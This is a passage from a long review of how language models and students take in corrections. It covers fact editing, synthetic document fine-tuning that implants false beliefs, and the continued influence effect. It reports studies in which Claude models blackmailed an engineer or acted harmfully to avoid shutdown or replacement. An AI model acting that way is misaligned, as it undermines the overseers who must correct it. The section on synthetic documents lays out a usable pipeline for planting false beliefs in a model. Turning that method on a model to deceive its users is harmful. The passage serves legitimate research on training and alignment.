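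That may be so, but all three openings mention the old answer, and attention heads are good at copying words from earlier in the prompt. A model that retained nothing about Biden's presidency might still output "Biden" after the name had appeared ten times. Testing the openings with a different wrong name would help settle this. If the model repeated any name it was given, the heads would be copying from the prompt. If only "Biden" changed the answer, the old fact would probably have survived the edit.

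The result is consistent with the finding by Holmov and colleagues that attention in later layers carries the new answer, because attention moves information about whatever the model has read. After a plain question, the strongest signal comes from the edited subject, but an opening that mentions Biden adds a competing signal.

### What later training does to an edit

Developers often train a model further after editing it, for example to follow instructions or to classify documents. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether edited facts survive this training as well as facts learned in pretraining do. They chose 50 facts that GPT-2 XL clearly knew and replaced each with a false one, using ROME and three other editing methods. They left another 100 facts it knew unedited. Then they fine-tuned the edited models on web pages,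 other facts, film reviews, or instructions with answers, after removing any text that shared key words with the tested facts.

Editing left the models able to give only about 80% of the facts that the researchers had not edited, but further training hardly changed that figure. Further training made the models lose many more of the edited facts, and the size of the loss depended on the editing method and the kind of training. Edits made with ROME lasted best when the new training used short factual sentences like those used for the edits, and lasted poorly when it used web pages, film reviews or instructions.

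The edits were fragile even though the models gave them high probability. After an edit with ROME, the new answer had an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the unedited facts that outlasted it. Wen and Zhang suggest that the unedited facts lasted longer because of how the model learned them. Pretraining presents a fact in many different wordings and probably spreads it over many layers, while an edit changes only one or a few layers, often using a single sentence.

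Their example of an edited fact about Windows Mobile 6.5, a Microsoft product, shows how an edit fades. The table gives the three most likely answers when the question is who developed the product. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20%, "the" 11% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
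| After 0.8 epochs of fine-tuning | Intel 18%, Apple 13%, IBM 6% |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

The edited answer, Apple, fades, but the model doesn't return to the original answer, Microsoft. More generally, the models tended to give a related wrong answer and seldom the original one. Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME is good at erasing old knowledge, but Holmov and colleagues concluded the opposite about the same method and model.

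The two findings may be compatible. Fine-tuning on unrelated text isn't aimed at the edit, so it can weaken the push towards Apple while leaving much of the push away from Microsoft. The mask was trained specifically to remove whatever was suppressing the old answers. If this is right, the fact about Microsoft is still in the model, but ordinary training is unlikely to uncover it. The pull back towards pretraining described earlier may then wear away an edit without restoring the fact it replaced.

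In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Most edits became less reliable after fine-tuning, but the size of the loss varied widely. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, fine-tuning all of GPT-2 XL's weights cut the edits' success rate from 93% to 25%. After 1,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the same kind of fine-tuning cut it only from 99.1% to 98.7%. The researchers also found that losing an edit doesn't always restore the original answer. One model had been edited to place a Frenchman's job in Philadelphia instead of Paris, but after fine-tuning its answer was London.

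Cheng and colleagues also tested facts about other subjects, which the edits were not supposed to change. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, the model favoured the right answer over the edited one on 72% of these facts. After fine-tuning of every layer, the figure was 73%, even though some of the edits had stopped working. This agrees with Wen and Zhang's finding that ordinary knowledge outlasts edits. But the score compares only two answers, and it may also rise because a fading edit affects other subjects less. Wen and Zhang's test is more direct but much smaller. Both comparisons set false edits against true facts. An edit that added a true fact missing from the model might last longer than a false one, because more of the model's existing knowledge would agree with it.

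The two studies reached different conclusions about how to protect an edit. Wen and Zhang found that edits to an early layer of GPT-2 XL survived as well as ordinary facts if they fine-tuned only the last few layers. Cheng and colleagues expected a similar result in Llama 2 but found the opposite. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, fine-tuning every layer left 91% of the edits working, while fine-tuning only the unedited layers left 60%. They suggest that each layer has to change more when fewer layers are trained. The studies used different models and editing methods, so a developer would do better to retest the edits after fine-tuning than to rely on either method. Checking only whether the old answer has come back would miss cases like Intel and London.

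Corrections fade in students too, but when they do, students usually return to the old belief, whereas the edited models often gave an answer they had not given before. In the delayed tests described earlier, some students went back to a misconception within two weeks of reading a refutation, and people who forgot a correction were more likely to repeat an error they had been confident in.

Everyday reminders may explain part of this difference. Wen and Zhang removed all the text that might have reminded their models of the original facts. After a physics class, students still see boxes stop when people stop pushing them, which reminds them of the old idea each time.

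## Training on many documents that assume the new belief

A language model learns that cakes bake at about 350°F from recipes, oven manuals and old forum threads, many of which mention the temperature only in passing. An edit gives the model the new fact in a sentence or two, which may be why edited facts fade sooner than ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on thousands of varied documents that take the new claim for granted, much as the model learned the old fact.

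### How the method works

Slocum and colleagues adapted a procedure that Rowan Wang and others published earlier in 2025. They took these steps to teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F.

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The cake description says that professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F. It also contains other bad tips, such as using frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
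2. A language model listed types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and then proposed specific documents of each type.
3. The language model wrote the documents, which averaged about 500 tokens, then criticised and revised each one.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mixed 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
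5. They used LoRA to fine-tune the target model on this mixture, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

The long description keeps the documents consistent. If the new belief is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, documents written separately might give different lengths for a year on Earth unless the description specifies one. In one test, Slocum and colleagues had a model improve a set of poor documents in different ways. Either making the documents more consistent with the description or stating the claim more directly considerably strengthened the belief of the model trained on them. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect.

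Training on so many documents about one subject can make a model bring it up when nobody has asked. One model learned false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and then mentioned the drug when asked how the US regulator assesses treatments for rare neurological diseases. The tag reduces this problem. It comes before the text but is left out of the loss, so the loss for a document with tokens x₁ to x_T is proportional to

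$$-\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{tag}, x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The model learns to start writing about hot ovens when it sees the tag, which never appears in normal use. It still gives the new temperature when someone asks about cakes. The web pages also help by giving the model practice at writing about other things. Even with the tag and the web pages, the trained models mentioned the subject of their training somewhat more often than the original model did.

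Writing 40,000 documents for one claim cost about $80 with one small commercial model and $16 with another. This is affordable for a few important claims, but MEMIT can edit a fact in under three seconds.

### Twenty-four false claims

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 70B one claim at a time from a list of 24, which they sorted into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Number of claims | Example |
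|---|---|---|
| Blatantly false | 9 | Cakes should bake at 450°F |
| Subtly false | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until they are three or four |
| False event from before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| False event from after it ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

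The last group is the weakest test of changing a belief. The model has no information about these events, so teaching it a false version is more like filling a gap in a student's knowledge. The original model also already treated many of the false versions as plausible. The paper's list describes some of the events as they really happened, such as the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, so it is unclear what the model learned about them.

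The researchers compared synthetic documents with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Anthropic's model Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the user's question) and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence facts and edited those into the model. AlphaEdit works best with short facts about a single subject, so the comparison put it at a disadvantage, especially on claims about complicated events.

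### Using the claim in other tasks

The earlier requests for oven code, bakery safety rules and a maintenance budget all test generality, the first part of belief depth. The budget is the most indirect test because it depends on how long ovens last, and Slocum and colleagues reason that this depends on how hot the ovens run. The researchers used another model to judge whether each answer better fitted the true or the false description, and left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

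Models with a system prompt and models trained on documents both used the false claims in all three kinds of task, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. The first two methods worked less reliably when the claim was blatantly false.

In one of the paper's examples, the false claim was that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Two models were asked whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The document-trained model recommended them and cited the invented research from its training. The AlphaEdit model gave arguments for both sides without mentioning Fibonacci.

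All the documents were in English, but the trained models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

These results are impressive, but some of the test questions may have been less indirect than they seem. The descriptions included possible consequences of the claims, so some of the documents may have discussed those consequences. If a document said that commercial bakeries need thicker gloves because of the 450°F ovens, a model asked about bakery safety could repeat that without inferring anything. Researchers could check by training a model without any of the documents about safety and asking it the same question.

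### Keeping the claim under pressure

The second part is robustness, which the researchers tested in three ways. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The document-trained models kept most of their false beliefs in these tests, except for some of the blatant ones. Prompted and edited models often gave theirs up. For example, after the warning about false training, the document-trained model still said that Kansas voters had passed the abortion amendment by 52% to 48%, when in fact 59% had voted against it. The prompted and edited models gave the real result. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a hybrid of prompting and document training that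 produced stronger beliefs than ordinary prompting, but those beliefs still did not survive repeated objections.

The debates were a weaker challenge than they sound. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent argued that such a narrow win could not have had such immediate legal effects, but never gave the real result. When the researchers supplied a web search result with the full true account, belief in the false claims fell a great deal. But a search result supporting a false claim also had a large effect on the original model, which had started with the correct belief, so models may defer to search results whatever they believed before.

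Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning would expose the false claims, using six claims and Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers. They tried four ways to lengthen its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, and none consistently weakened the beliefs. One answer about cakes included the common advice of 350°F but still gave 450°F as the conclusion. The model's position changed partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

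A model could pass many of these tests by only pretending to believe what it was trained on. To check for this, the researchers asked questions where a false answer could cause harm. For the subtle claims and the earlier events, the document-trained model gave the false answer much more often than a model that was only told to pretend the claim was true.

### What the probes found

The third part of belief depth concerns the model's internal representations. The researchers trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements about categories, such as whether a name refers to a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to the true and false versions of each implanted claim. A claim passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

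Most claims passed the probe, except the most blatantly false ones, whether the model had learned them from documents or read them in a system prompt. But models that had read the claims in a prompt often abandoned them when challenged. The probe may therefore detect what the model treats as true in that conversation, which is weaker than lasting belief.

A stricter test checked whether any direction in the activations could separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers taught 20 false and 20 true claims to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all the false events from after the training data ended and on three of the five false events from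 before then.

Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe seemed to rely partly on whether a statement was about something normal or unusual. The researchers helped control for this by including true claims taught by the same method, because the probe could not then succeed just by recognising synthetic text. When they left those true claims out, the probe detected more of the false events.

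### Why blatant falsehoods stay brittle

The model trained on the false law of gravity used an inverse cube when solving physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating that law, it correctly identified the law as wrong. Training on blatantly false claims also worked poorly when the model had to choose between the true and false descriptions side by side.

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict these failures before any training by asking the original model multiple-choice questions and recording how much probability it gave to the false answers. That probability explained close to 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's 1-to-10 ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted much less. The 60% is a rough figure because it comes from only 24 claims, but a developer could use the same quick check to predict which corrections will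 need the most work.

Models usually began to believe false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, they gave the false answer to most direct questions about the subtle claims and earlier events, while belief in the blatant claims kept rising up to 40,000. Belief stayed level or rose with model size across several families of models, from 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

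### Varied documents and varied practice

Repeating a small set of documents is a poor substitute for writing new ones when the claim is hard to believe. One such claim was that programmers commonly use the comment "ignore below" to make reviewers skip code. With the same amount of training, belief in this claim was 80% when the researchers used 40,000 different documents and 50% when they used 2,000.

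The variety of the documents also affects how widely the model uses a claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to produce them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others on direct questions but much worse on questions that required applying the claim to something else, so a developer who tested only direct questions would see no reason to make the documents more varied.

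Training on many documents that assume the new belief matches diSessa's advice to teachers to have students practise a concept in many settings. A class that has only restated "gravity is the only force on the coin" in different words may not apply the idea to a basketball. For a model that believed an upward force acts on a tossed coin as it rises, a developer could generate a juggling guide, a student's lab report, video game code and an account of a high jump that all use the correct idea.

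This training is only partly like a student's varied practice. The student has to choose which idea to use and then finds out whether the choice was right, while the model only predicts documents in which the writer has already chosen.

Science teachers also recommend giving a causal explanation. The descriptions Slocum and colleagues used contained supporting reasons, most of them invented. The reasons in one example conversation for the cake claim are that the higher temperature gives a perfect dark crust and makes the cake rise quickly and evenly. But the experiments on variety don't separate the effect of these reasons from the effect of training on the claim in many different documents. A direct test would compare two equally varied sets of documents, one with explanations and one without.

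The people and institutions named in the documents made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but the rewritten documents were also more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

### Models that write their own study material

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. The researchers gave a model a document and prompted it to suggest ways of learning the contents. For a list of people who had won an engineering award, the suggestions included making a timeline, writing a song with the winners' names and linking each winner to something familiar. The model then carried out each suggestion, and the researchers trained it on the text it produced.

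They tested this on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles. Llama 3.1 8B had probably been pretrained on these articles but could answer few of the questions. They trained separate copies of the model on different material, and each method that generated new text used about 4 billion words of it.

| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7% |
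| The original articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases of the articles | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 63% |
| Active Reading aimed at a trivia test | 66% |
| No further training, but with the article in the prompt | 66% |

The best version of Active Reading scored 66% from memory, as well as the untrained model did with the right article in front of it. A larger model with the article scored 91%, so a score above 66% is possible with these articles.

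Lin and colleagues found that Active Reading's advantage did not come from covering more of the answers. The generated questions and answers covered the most, but training on them worked less well. The Active Reading texts overlapped less with one another, and Lin and colleagues think this variety explains their success. That explanation fits what Slocum and colleagues found, but it rests on a comparison of a few methods that also differ in other ways.

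The 8-billion-weight model also learned more from its own study material (66%) than from material written by a 70-billion-weight model (62%). The larger model did better with its own material too (77% against 72%). Perhaps a model learns best from text close to what it already knows, as teachers often say of students.

At first, when the model was trained on 16 times as many articles, it recalled much less about the original ones and sometimes confused related facts. When asked who won the engineering award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. Training with larger updates and more of the ordinary pretraining text restored the lost recall. The researchers eventually generated a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia. A model trained on them answered 23.5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 17.1% for a Llama model about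 50 times its size.

The Active Reading experiments tested memory for facts the model mostly lacked, so they provide little evidence about replacing a false belief. Active Reading also worked less well when questions needed reasoning. On a set of questions about company finances, the trained model answered 27% correctly, while the untrained model got 44% when given the relevant documents in its prompt.

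### Teaching the reasons as well

Work on models' values and behaviour gives a clearer test of whether reasons help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different synthetic documents, then on identical conversations in which an assistant stated its preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the second's by a fondness for American culture. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

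The model could have drawn different lessons from the conversations alone, and the documents specified which one to draw. A correction can be just as ambiguous. A learner could take "Gravity is the only force on the coin" as a fact about coins, about objects moving upwards or about everything that is no longer in contact with the hand. An explanation makes clear how far the idea extends.

Li and colleagues also trained models on documents about five rules of conduct and tested whether the models would take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Explaining the reasons for each rule reduced the harmful actions, and so did adding many detailed subrules instead, at a similar total length. The explanations did more to stop models from twisting the rules to justify harm. On one model, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

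Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a larger difference when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour. The original model acted harmfully in 22% of the fictional dilemmas they tested, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the figure fell to about 3%. The researchers found much the same with equal numbers of examples, so the extra benefit didn't come from having more of them.

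All of this concerns how a model should behave. We don't yet know whether an explanation would help as much with a factual correction, although the cheese experiment gives some reason to expect that it would.

### Making the documents work

Several of these projects found that revising the documents mattered more than writing a good first draft. In one dataset of ethical advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite every answer to fit its guidelines more closely. Training on the rewritten answers cut harmful behaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision strengthened belief, but a second round added nothing and sometimes weakened it slightly.

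Some faults can be seen only by comparing many documents. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example looked sensible, but nearly all of them showed the model asking, so it learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team now has a language model look through batches of documents for repeated patterns and count how often each occurs in the whole set. A developer who checked documents written to correct a fact might find that every one calls the new fact surprising, which is the quirk that helped the probe.

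The format of the training data also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught knowledge better than conversations with the same content. They suggest that a model learns facts from documents in pretraining and mainly learns how to use those facts from conversations. But Slocum and colleagues found that conversations worked as well as documents when they trained on both the user's and the assistant's words.

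Google DeepMind spent weeks on document training that failed or damaged the model's other abilities. The researchers suspect it helped to start with a model that had not yet been trained to hold conversations, and to add that training afterwards. They also found that models could list the traits in the documents before showing them in conversation, so a developer who tested only whether a model could list the traits would have stopped training too soon.

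### Would a true correction be easier?

Slocum and colleagues taught true claims only as a control for the probes, but their results suggest two opposite predictions about correcting a real misconception. The first is that correction should be easier, because the model's other knowledge would support the truth.

The second prediction follows from the link between probability and success. A model that firmly holds a misconception gives the true answer a low probability, just as an ordinary model gives a low probability to 450°F. If low probability is itself the obstacle, a true correction will be as hard to teach as a blatant falsehood. The correction should be easier to teach if the obstacle is instead conflict with the model's other knowledge, and low probability is only a sign of that conflict. To test this, researchers would need to pair true and false claims that a model finds equally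 unlikely, then train it on equally good documents about each.

The closest thing to a real case is work by Kutasov and colleagues, who think Claude had learned from science fiction to expect an AI in a dramatic situation to behave badly. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 acted harmfully more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's guidelines, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Some of the benefit lasted through later training aimed at making models harmless. This suggests that documents can change something a model absorbed in pretraining. But an expectation about how characters behave is not a true-or-false claim, and it may have much less other knowledge supporting it than the idea that motion needs a force does.

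## Why a corrected answer may leave reasoning uncorrected

Most corrections are far shorter than a set of synthetic documents. They withdraw a claim and leave the reader to work out which other conclusions to abandon. People often fail to do this even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this failure the continued influence effect and have studied it since the late 1980s. In 2026, researchers looked for a similar failure in language models by teaching them false capital cities and then the true ones.

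### The warehouse fire

The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the best-known experiments in 1994. American students read a series of short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse. A fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet. A police investigator then reports that the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Further messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which paint and gas would explain well. Near the end, the investigator reports that the closet had in fact been empty.

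The students then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" A control group had read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the messages about equally well, but the students who had read about the paint and gas mentioned these materials much more often in their answers. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, put the difference at about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. They found the effect again in 44 French speakers, using multiple-choice questions.

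Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, had already tested whether merely mentioning paint and gas is enough to prompt inferences about them. In one version of the story, a shop across the street sold them, and the closet was empty. Most of these students (80%) remembered what the shop sold, but they made an average of only 1.1 inferences involving such materials. Students who read that the materials were in the closet, and then that they weren't, made 3.4. Those who never saw a correction made 3.9, which was not reliably different from 3.4. The students seem to have used the paint and gas because these materials explained the fire.

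Most of this did not show up when the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Only 13% of all the students, including those who had no reason to doubt the claim, named the paint and gas. A low score on the direct question is therefore weak evidence of what information people will use when they explain the smoke or the explosions.

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, found that a false claim influenced students' reasoning just as much when the correction came in the very next message as when it came later. The influence therefore didn't come only from conclusions the students had drawn before the correction and couldn't trace and undo. They must have gone on using the claim after they knew it was false.

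### Why another cause helped

A second experiment in the 1993 paper compared a bare denial with a denial plus a different explanation. Some students read that the closet was empty and then that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums. The table gives the average number of inferences that fitted each cause.

| What the students read | Paint and gas | Arson |
|---|---|---|
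| Paint and gas in the closet, with no correction | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet and signs of arson | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| An empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Denial alone barely reduced students' inferences about paint and gas. When the correction also offered arson as the cause, students made only slightly more of these inferences than those who had never read about paint and gas. Even those students scored above zero, because the researchers also counted any mention of carelessness. Arson with petrol explains the explosions and the oily smoke, which a denial alone leaves without a cause.

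But students who had read the alternative explanation, arson, still referred to the paint or gas 3.3 times on average across all the memory tests, compared with 3.7 after a bare denial and 0.3 when the story never mentioned them. Part of the benefit may also come from the question format, since someone who answers "arson" has less reason to add the paint or gas, whether or not they still believe it was a cause.

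In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) reran the 1994 version online with 78 people. Both kinds of correction reduced references to the paint and gas, but the researchers couldn't tell whether adding the alternative cause had helped. The two corrected groups had only 21 and 25 people, so this is weak evidence against the earlier result. Other studies have found a benefit, so supplying an alternative cause is probably good advice, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

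### A gap in the story or a failure of memory

There are two main explanations for continued influence. The first is that when people read a retraction, they don't fully revise their situation model, the picture of an event that they build from a text and from what they already know. Paint and gas connect the short circuit to the explosions, so removing them leaves a gap in the story, and readers may prefer a complete story with a false part to an incomplete one.

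According to the second explanation, people store both the claim and the retraction, and the failure occurs later, at recall. A question about explosions brings the gas cylinders to mind automatically, whereas remembering that the closet was empty takes effort. If that effort fails, people answer from the claim alone.

Both explanations can be true, and many findings fit either. In the 1993 experiment, 95% of the students who read a bare denial remembered it, but they still relied on the paint and gas. Only 75% of those who also read about arson remembered the denial, yet they relied on the paint and gas less. This favours the first explanation, although a student who recalls the denial when asked about it may not think of it while explaining the smoke.

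*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports a more direct test. Its 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish, that a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later that there was no evidence against the company. The claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a blogger with little credibility. Half the participants learned who the source was just before reading each statement, and the other half just after.

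If people reason from a model they built while reading, a source's credibility should affect their judgments only when they learn about it before reading. If the problem lies in retrieval, credibility should matter even when they learn about it afterward, because everyone knew the sources by the time they made their judgments. Credibility affected judgments only when people learned about it beforehand, as the first explanation predicts. Participants' answers to questions about their understanding, asked as the story unfolded, accounted for all of the effect of the first source's credibility and part of the effect of the retractor's.

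This is good evidence for the first explanation, with some reservations. Stopping to answer questions encourages people to build a situation model, so ordinary readers may rely less on one. The questions during the story also resembled the final measure, which makes it less surprising that one predicted the other. Hey and colleagues also report some effects that incomplete updating alone can't explain.

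Attempts to reduce the effect suggest that memory also matters. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a study of eye movements during reading, found that when the text reminded people of the original claim, they showed less continued influence and remembered the retraction better. Refutation texts state the misconception for a similar reason. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that telling people about the effect in advance helped, but some influence remained.

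### How much influence is left

The warehouse fire makes continued influence look enormous, but the average across studies is much smaller. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies of 6,527 people and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05, leaving aside its sign. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r converts to a difference in standard deviations:

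$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

This gives a d of about 0.1, compared with 1.5 in the original experiment. The average was only just distinguishable from zero.

Misconceptions are not easy to correct. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had a much larger effect on misinformation that researchers had made up (a correlation of 0.48) than on misinformation from the real world (0.14). Participants have no earlier beliefs about invented details, such as the contents of a closet, but a student's belief that motion needs a force rests on years of experience. The lower figure is therefore probably the better guide to how well corrections work on students' misconceptions.

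A dispute over misinformation about science shows how much depends on what goes into an average. Chan and Albarracin (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, concluded that attempts to debunk it were, on average, not successful. After they had corrected some errors in the data, the average effect was 0.11, which could have been due to chance. But they had combined two measures. Suppose that b₀ is a person's belief before the misinformation, b₁ the belief after it, b₂ the belief after the correction, and s the standard deviation. Then

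$$\text{correction} = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{s} \qquad\qquad \text{persistence} = \frac{b_2 - b_0}{s}$$

The meta-analysis counted persistence as negative and averaged it with correction. If a fake study raises belief that eating ants cures COVID from 10 to 50 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 30, the correction has removed 20 points and left 20, so the average is zero. In a study that measures both, a zero therefore means that the correction reversed half of the increase in belief.

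A correction can reduce a false belief without eliminating it. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares someone who calls such a correction ineffective to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses five, and concludes that the diet had no effect. When he separated the reduction in belief from the belief that remained, corrections had reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations and 0.39 remained. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

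In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they never claimed corrections do nothing, and that by debunking they meant defeating a false belief, not just weakening it. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects, so the combined figure let them use more of the data. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions, with ineffective corrections missing from one set of studies and weak persistence missing from the other. Combining the sets made the results look more balanced, but opposite biases don't necessarily cancel out.

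Their combined average is useful for judging whether a correction removes more of the misinformation's effect than it leaves. Most readers will want to know whether corrections work, and the average is a poor measure of that. Simmons warns against citing even his own separate averages, because the studies behind them differ so much. The safest conclusion is that corrections usually reduce a false belief without removing it, and that how much of it remains depends heavily on the belief.

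### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu designed the card game mentioned earlier to test whether a model's direct answers predict its decisions. They train a model on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The model then helps a second player find the capital of France among eight city cards. The second player follows a fixed rule and has no geographic information. It asks seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the eight cities, and the model answers from memory.

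Each city has its own pattern of correct answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. These are three of the eight patterns on an example board.

| City | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rome | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single mistake doesn't change the result. A model that answered every question as if the capital were Berlin would produce the second row. If it instead followed Berlin on questions 1 and 2 and Paris on questions 5 and 6, its answers would differ in two places from each of the patterns for Paris, Berlin and Rome. The rule would then have to break the tie using how strongly the model favoured each answer. A partly learned falsehood can therefore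 make the rule pick an unrelated city, such as Rome.

Training on false capitals did cause many errors of this kind. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, got 88% of boards right after training on true capitals and 62% after matched training on false ones. It chose the false capital only 10 percentage points more often, so in most of the extra mistakes it chose some other city.

A model could also answer a direct question correctly after losing most of its preference for the true answer. After a smaller dose of false statements, a model with half a billion weights still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In those cases, its average preference for the true name fell from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, or from nearly 100 million to one to about 1.2 to one per token. These 15 facts passed the direct test but accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice changed from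 the true capital to the false one.

Whether a false belief affects a model's answer can depend on whether the model uses that belief to reach it. Tian and Rizoiu took a model that had learned that Chile's capital is Berlin and asked it which currency is used in Chile's capital. When it gave only the answer, it said the Chilean peso. When it had to name the capital first, it said Berlin and then the euro. Only four questions from a single trained model passed all the checks for this test, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. The model may also have given the short answer without using the capital, since a model can know a country's currency directly.

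### Correcting the capitals

The researchers tested whether a correction would repair decisions as well as answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They first trained the model on text in which they had replaced every true statement about 11 capitals with a false one, then trained it for the same number of updates on the true statements. They also trained a clean model with true statements in both stages. They repeated this three times with different capitals.

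After the correction, the previously misled models chose the true capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, they chose it on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picking. The clean models chose it on 88.4% of boards after the same correction.

More training of any kind might have harmed the game, so the researchers also continued some models on text that left out the 11 capitals, which they call replay. With G for accuracy in the game, they calculated

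$$\Delta = \left(G_{\text{misled}}^{\text{corrected}} - G_{\text{misled}}^{\text{replay}}\right) - \left(G_{\text{clean}}^{\text{corrected}} - G_{\text{clean}}^{\text{replay}}\right)$$

A negative Δ means that correction, compared with replay, lowered the misled model's score more than the clean model's. Δ was −67, −27 and −72 percentage points in the three runs. However, replay does not remove the falsehoods. In a related experiment, it increased the number of prompts on which misled models gave the false capital, from 121 to 146 out of 165.

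Despite an initial resemblance, these models made different mistakes from the readers of the warehouse story. The readers remembered the correction but kept reasoning from the withdrawn claim, so their mistakes pointed to paint and gas. The corrected models chose the old false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, while random picking would have chosen it about a hundred times. They said "true" to 50% of the questions where that was correct and to 49% of those where it wasn't, so their answers gave the rule almost no information.

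Some questions put the true and false capitals in the same group, so a model should give the same answer whichever one it believes. The corrected models got 39% of these right, compared with 86% for the clean models. The corrected models had largely lost the ability to use what they knew about Paris in this kind of question, and had not gone back to believing that the capital was Berlin.

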